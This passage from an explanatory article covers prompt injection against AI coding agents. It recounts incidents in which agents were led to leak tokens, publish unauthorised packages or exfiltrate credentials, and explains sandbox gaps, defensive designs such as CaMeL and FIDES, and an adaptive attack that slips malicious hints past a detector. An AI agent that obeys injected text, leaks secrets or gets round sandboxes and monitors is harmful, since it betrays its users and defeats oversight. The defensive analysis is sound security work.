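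At Trivy, a widely used security scanner made by Aqua Security, the bot stole a personal access token with much broader permissions. Nineteen minutes after the workflow ran, someone used the token to change the repository directly. According to Sharma, the attacker then made the repository private, deleted years of releases and published a suspicious file to a marketplace for editor extensions.

The bot ran its code on both build servers, and the difference in damage came largely from what each token allowed. Two cases can't show how often narrow permissions contain an attack, and the bot may have tried harder at Trivy. Sharma's company also sells network monitoring for build servers. His article gives two counts of the projects where the bot's code ran, at least four of seven and at least six of seven. The account of the Trivy attack is more reliable because it draws on Aqua Security's own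 disclosure.

A successful injection can lead to the same kind of loss. Tenki, which sells an automated code reviewer, describes a February 2026 attack on the coding agent Cline. By its account, an injected issue title led the agent that sorted Cline's issues to expose a token for publishing npm packages. The attackers used the token to release an unauthorised version of Cline, which installed a different, harmless AI agent and stayed available for up to eight hours. Sorting issues doesn't require permission to publish software, so the agent should not have been able to reach the token.

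Microsoft (2026) found a related weakness in Anthropic's own package. The package could remove secrets from the environment of shell commands, but that protection did not cover its file-reading tool, which an agent could use to read the workflow's Anthropic API key and possibly other credentials. Anthropic fixed this in Claude Code 2.1.128 by blocking access to the sensitive system files. Microsoft began the research after noticing injection attempts in public repositories.

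Hamsen and colleagues recommend keeping sensitive secrets out of the step that runs the model. In their example, the model is allowed to read one file, which contains a pull request's title, and write the pull request's category to another. The next step checks that the category is one of three permitted words. Only the final step, which applies the category as a label, receives the GitHub token. The model's step still needs an API key, the kind of secret Microsoft was able to read. Limiting the file-reading tool to one named file helps protect that key.

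### Broken builds and disabled sandboxes

Builds and tests often need access that nobody expected. Anthropic's documentation says that Docker, which many projects use to run their services, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox. Most database clients can't connect from it, and on macOS some common command-line tools fail their security checks. In May 2026, users on Cursor's forum reported sandboxes that couldn't look up network names or start the shell.

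The agent can also waste time retrying a blocked command, as Haugland describes Cursor's agents doing. Cursor then changed the harness to tell the model which restriction had caused the failure and, in some cases, to suggest asking for more access. The agents recovered much better after this change. However, the same suggestion could prompt a hijacked agent to ask for permission to bypass the restrictions, so these requests still need careful review.

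Users respond to such failures by making exceptions. Claude Code lets them list programs that run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. This can undo much of the protection. If an exception covers a script in the project, the agent can edit the script and then run it without limits. Even when a company requires the sandbox, developers can usually add exceptions in their own settings. Allowing access to one more folder or site is safer when that is enough to make the program work.

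Others don't use the sandbox at all. In February 2026, Haugland reported that a third of requests on supported platforms ran in Cursor's sandbox, but didn't explain the other two thirds. The makers of the editor Zed defend their looser defaults by saying that a "disabled sandbox is not a very effective sandbox". That is a fair point for users who would otherwise give their agents full access, but it is less convincing for a build server, where a team can set up the exceptions once and test them before the agent reads a stranger's text.

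Missing packages are probably the most common problem, because setting up a project usually means downloading them. Codex's cloud version therefore installs the packages the user has specified before the agent starts, with network access and any secrets she has configured. It then removes the secrets and, by default, disconnects the network, so an injection that the agent reads later can't reach either. But the agent can't download another package if it turns out to need one, unless the user has allowed network access. And a malicious package installed during setup, like the infected versions of Nx, would run while the secrets were still there.

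## Agent designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

A sandbox limits what a hijacked agent can do. Some researchers instead try to build agents that injected text can't hijack, even if it fools a model inside the agent. The principle behind these designs, from *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025), is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. The protection doesn't depend on a model recognising the attack, so making the injected text more persuasive shouldn't help the attacker.

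### Which combinations of powers are dangerous

The simplest way to apply the principle is to look at what an agent can do in one session. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out, because an attacker can use the three together to steal the data. He later cited a coding example from PromptArmor, a security company, which had shown that hidden text in a web page posing as an integration guide could make Google's Antigravity editor collect credentials and code from the user's workspace. The editor then sent them out by opening a malicious site in its browser.

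Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally

If a task needs all three, the agent should require supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta's rule is broader than Willison's because it also covers changes the agent makes, so it applies to an injection that deletes files or adds a backdoor without sending anything out.

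An ordinary coding session has all three properties. The agent reads a stranger's README, the user's keys are on the same disk, and the agent can run commands and use the network. The table shows what happens when the user removes one of them.

| What the user removes | How she can do it | What an injection could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text | Give the agent only code and documents from known authors | Little, unless an attacker gets text into a trusted source |
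| Private data and sensitive systems | Use a container with no credentials or private code | Damage the project copy or misuse the connection |
| The way out | Turn off the network | Change the project's code, which the user may run later |

When a developer runs an agent on a cloned repository, she can't remove the untrusted text, because the agent has to read it to do the task, but she can remove the private data. On her own private project, the code itself is private, so she has to restrict the agent's network access or the text it reads. Meta describes a hypothetical internal coding agent that restricts the text. Its harness filters everything entering the context by author, and people review material that the filter has wrongly excluded.

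Turning off the network removes one part of Willison's combination but doesn't satisfy Meta's rule, because the agent still edits files. The rule would require someone to approve those edits, and the evidence on approval prompts gives little reason to rely on that approval. Meta mentions a user blindly confirming a warning as one way its designs can fail.

An agent can also change configuration partway through a session. In Meta's example, it first uses the internet without access to private data, then loses the ability to communicate before it gets access to internal systems. A harness could let a coding agent read documentation and download packages, then disconnect it from the internet before giving it access to private code. The connection has to stay off afterwards because anything the agent read online is still in its context.

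### Planning first and quarantining the reader

A designer can let an agent keep a capability but stop untrusted text from deciding how the agent uses it. In the plan-then-execute design, the agent writes a fixed list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. Suppose the user asks the agent to summarize the project's open issues and save the summary to summary.txt. The plan has two calls, one to fetch the issues and one to write the file. An injection in an issue can spoil the summary, but it can't add a third call that uploads the user's keys.

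Planning tool calls in advance gives weaker protection when a tool can do many different things. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an injection can still change the inputs to planned calls. A coding agent's shell tool can install, delete or upload, depending on the command it receives. If the plan fixes the call to the shell but takes the command from a README, it puts almost no limit on what an injection in that README can make the agent do.

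Willison proposed a stricter separation in 2023, known as the dual LLM pattern. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. The quarantined model's answer could contain an injection, so the harness stores the answer in a named variable and hides its contents from the privileged model. The privileged model can still choose where the variable goes, and ordinary software inserts the contents when the tool runs.

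The harness can instead restrict the answer to a form that cannot contain an instruction, as in the build-server workflow that Hamsen and colleagues recommend.

### A small coding task in CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) plans first and uses a quarantined model. A privileged model writes a Python program from the user's request, and an execution layer runs it while tracking where each value came from (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*).

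Suppose the user asks the agent to find the Python version that the README requires and save it in a file. In simplified form, the program might be:

```
readme  = read_file("README.md")
version = quarantined_model("Which Python version is required?", readme)
write_file("version.txt", version)
```

The privileged model writes all three lines from the request and the tool descriptions, before anything opens the README. When the first line runs, CaMeL stores the file's text in `readme` and tags it as coming from an untrusted source.

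Suppose the README also contains an instruction to upload the user's keys. The quarantined model reads the instruction when the second line runs and may try to follow it, but the model can only return text. CaMeL stores that text in `version`, which inherits the untrusted tag because it was derived from `readme`.

CaMeL checks the call in the third line against a security policy before running it. The policy might allow untrusted text in this file or require the user's approval. The attacker can't choose a different file, because the privileged model wrote the file name, and she can't cause an upload, because the program contains no line that uploads anything. She can still make the quarantined model return the wrong version.

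Programs can also contain branches, such as one for projects that need a database and one for projects that don't. Untrusted data can influence which branch runs, but it can't add a new one.

CaMeL's tags are useful even for an agent in a sandbox. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL can check each tool call based on where its data came from, while a sandbox applies general permissions. For example, a policy that uses the tags could forbid sending private data to GitHub even if the sandbox's network rules allow access to the site.

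Suppose the user asks the agent to set up the whole project. The privileged model doesn't know the commands, because they are in the README. It could write a program that uses the quarantined model to extract the commands and then runs whatever that model returns. The attacker would then be choosing the commands, even though the agent was following its plan exactly. A sensible policy would block any command tagged as untrusted, so the user would have to approve each one or do without the set-up.

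CaMeL also reduces the share of easier tasks that agents complete. Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, tested it on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. Attack success fell from 41.5% to 0%, but task completion fell from 61.9% to 30.9%. To save computation, the researchers had allowed the privileged model fewer retries. They say CaMeL's original paper reports about 35% completion, which would still be a large drop.

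Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's designers, call its downside comparatively modest and expect it to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Hu and colleagues were promoting a rival design and used a fairly weak model, so their result may overstate the downside for current models. CaMeL is also significantly slower than simple filters and prompt changes, according to *ToolFence* (2026), because its programs are usually longer than ordinary tool requests.

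### Labels that follow the data

FIDES, a Microsoft design, doesn't need a complete program at the start. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to each piece of data. One says whether it is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data x and y, the result is trusted only if both are, and

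readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Labels on each piece of data record whether it is trusted and who may read it. If Ana, Ben and Cara may read a design note, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read a bug report, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. The harness checks the labels before a tool call. One policy allows a consequential call only if the decision to make it and its arguments come from trusted data. Another allows the agent to send data only if every recipient may read it.

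These rules soon stop a simple agent's work. Once the agent reads a README, its whole context and every later decision become untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing the README's text in a variable as soon as it arrives. The main model can query a quarantined model about the text and restrict the answer to a form such as yes or no. For example, it could check whether the project needs a database and choose its next step accordingly. A policy can allow the answer to influence that choice because a yes or no is very unlikely to carry an injection.

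Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. By their count, 152 injections succeeded against the basic agent and none against FIDES with its policies on. With the policies off, 21 succeeded, because the main model could still bring the hidden text into its own context. The table gives the share of tasks completed without an attack.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
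|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent with labels and policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Average completion across the four settings fell from 84% for the basic agent to 42% with labels and policies, and FIDES raised it to 50%. With o1, a stronger model from the same period, FIDES's lead over the basic agent with labels and policies grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

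The banking failures are the most relevant to coding. Many of those tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks the resulting actions because the file is untrusted. A coding agent that has to follow a README would have the same problem.

FIDES also has to label the text that models write. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that labels can be lost when a model paraphrases or combines its inputs, and that distrusting everything derived from untrusted text could block much of an agent's useful work. As a precaution, FIDES gives a model's output the combined labels of everything the model received.

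### Why debugging breaks a fixed plan

To fix a bug, a coding agent works much like a programmer. It runs a test, reads the error, opens the file named there, changes something and runs the test again. It can't know the second step until it has seen the result of the first. A program written in advance can include branches for predictable outcomes, as *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) does for agents that operate a screen, but nobody can list all the errors that an unfamiliar project might produce.

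For coding agents, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a quarantined model convert third-party documentation into a strictly formatted description of the software's functions, with function names limited to perhaps 30 characters. The agent could then use unfamiliar software without reading untrusted prose, but it would lose the explanations and examples that programmers often need. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give no test results for this design.

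*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) tests a design on real bugs. Agents that read untrusted text are quarantined and can pass information to the other agents only as numbers, yes-or-no values or choices from a fixed list. One quarantined agent reads the bug report, explores the code, and passes on a bug category, the likely size of the fix, and the numbers of the files and lines that seem relevant. A planning agent that has never seen the report uses these details to write three possible plans. A quarantined judge, which has seen the report, picks one by its number, and a privileged agent carries it out.

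Hu and colleagues' Twin Agent design lets a little free text pass between two agents. The Explore Agent reads the bug report but can't execute anything, while the Safe Agent runs commands but never sees the report. At each step, the Explore Agent can send the Safe Agent a hint of up to 100 characters. It follows the Safe Agent's progress, so it only has to supply what is missing. The harness checks each hint with an injection detector.

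Both teams used GPT-5.2 and bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real GitHub issues. They put the injections in the bug reports.

| Design | Bugs tested | Fixed, undefended agent | Fixed, with the design | Attack success, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted data types (Jacob and colleagues) | 180 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9%, 0% |
| No communication from the quarantined side (Hu and colleagues) | 232 | 61.2% | 0% | 97.0%, 0% |
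| Short hints (Hu and colleagues) | 232 | 61.2% | 62.5% | 97.0%, 0% |

The zero in the middle row is unsurprising, because the agent that had to fix the bug never learned what the bug was. The result shows that complete separation is useless for this task, but it doesn't measure how CaMeL or FIDES would perform.

Using restricted data types reduced the number of bugs fixed by about a third. Jacob and colleagues say this is because ordinary language is important in real bug reports. A list of suspicious lines shows where to look, but not what the user expected to happen. Designing the format also took considerable testing.

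Short hints seem to cause almost no loss in completed tasks, and the small gain in the table amounts to about three bugs. But each task costs roughly twice as much to run, and the protection is no longer guaranteed. A yes or no carries one bit of information, and a choice from 50 categories carries fewer than six bits. A 100-character hint, drawn from the 95 characters on an English keyboard, can carry more than 650 bits, enough for a short command.

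Hu and colleagues tested this weakness with an adaptive attack. They used a program to search for short malicious hints, then planted instructions in bug reports for the Explore Agent to pass the hints on. In a separate test of this step, the agent always passed them on. In full runs, malicious hints got past the detector at least once in 57 of the 232 tasks, and in 11 of those (4.7% of all tasks) the Safe Agent carried out the attack. When the researchers repeated the 11 tasks five times each, no attack succeeded. Success therefore depends largely on chance, but an attacker who can try many projects needs only an occasional success.

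Neither test covers injections in a cloned repository. Both teams assumed that the bug report was hostile and the project's own files were safe, and in both designs the agent that acts can read those files. That assumption suits a maintainer who receives bug reports from strangers. But if a stranger wrote the repository, an injection in a README or code comment would reach the acting agent directly.

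### What the guarantees leave out

Peters-Gill and colleagues define the main guarantee as control-flow integrity: an agent's tool calls stay within a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information. The guarantee depends on that information being free of an attacker's text. In FIDES, for example, the system message and tool descriptions count as trusted. If the planner reads a malicious MCP server's tool descriptions or a cloned repository's rules file, the attacker can influence the plan itself. Malicious text that the user pastes into her request also gets past a plan-first design, because the request is trusted.

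False information can also do harm without containing an instruction. A bug report might blame a security check for a crash that has another cause. If an agent believed the report, it could remove the check while following its plan and doing exactly what the user asked. Jacob and colleagues exclude this kind of deception from their guarantee. Restricted data types don't prevent it either, since a file number can point to the wrong file.

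This gap is especially serious for coding agents because they produce programs. In CaMeL, an injection can't add an upload to the agent's plan. But if the plan lets a quarantined model write code after reading a stranger's text, the injection might put the upload in that code, which would run later, outside the agent's control. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar attack, in which the agent adds a reference to a malicious package and the user installs it when the build fails. A policy could keep untrusted text out of source files, but it would also block many ordinary fixes.

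FIDES's confidentiality guarantee covers direct flows of data, but not what an observer could infer from the order or timing of the agent's tool calls. These indirect leaks are usually small, and Costa and colleagues argue that preventing them would make the agent too restricted to be useful.

The guarantees can also fail when protected agents work together, such as when a coding agent hands part of a task to another agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents running GPT-5.2 and planted an injection in a database. The agent that read the database and the agent that coordinated the work both kept to their plans, but the coordinator included a summary of the data in its request to the third agent, whose job was to send messages. The third agent treated the whole request as its user's instruction, so its privileged model read the injection and added an email to the attacker.

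One design for multi-agent systems sends trusted instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels, with the labels attached. On a benchmark adapted from AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with the separate channels. Protecting each agent on its own stopped nearly all the attacks, but it couldn't guarantee the safety of the whole system.
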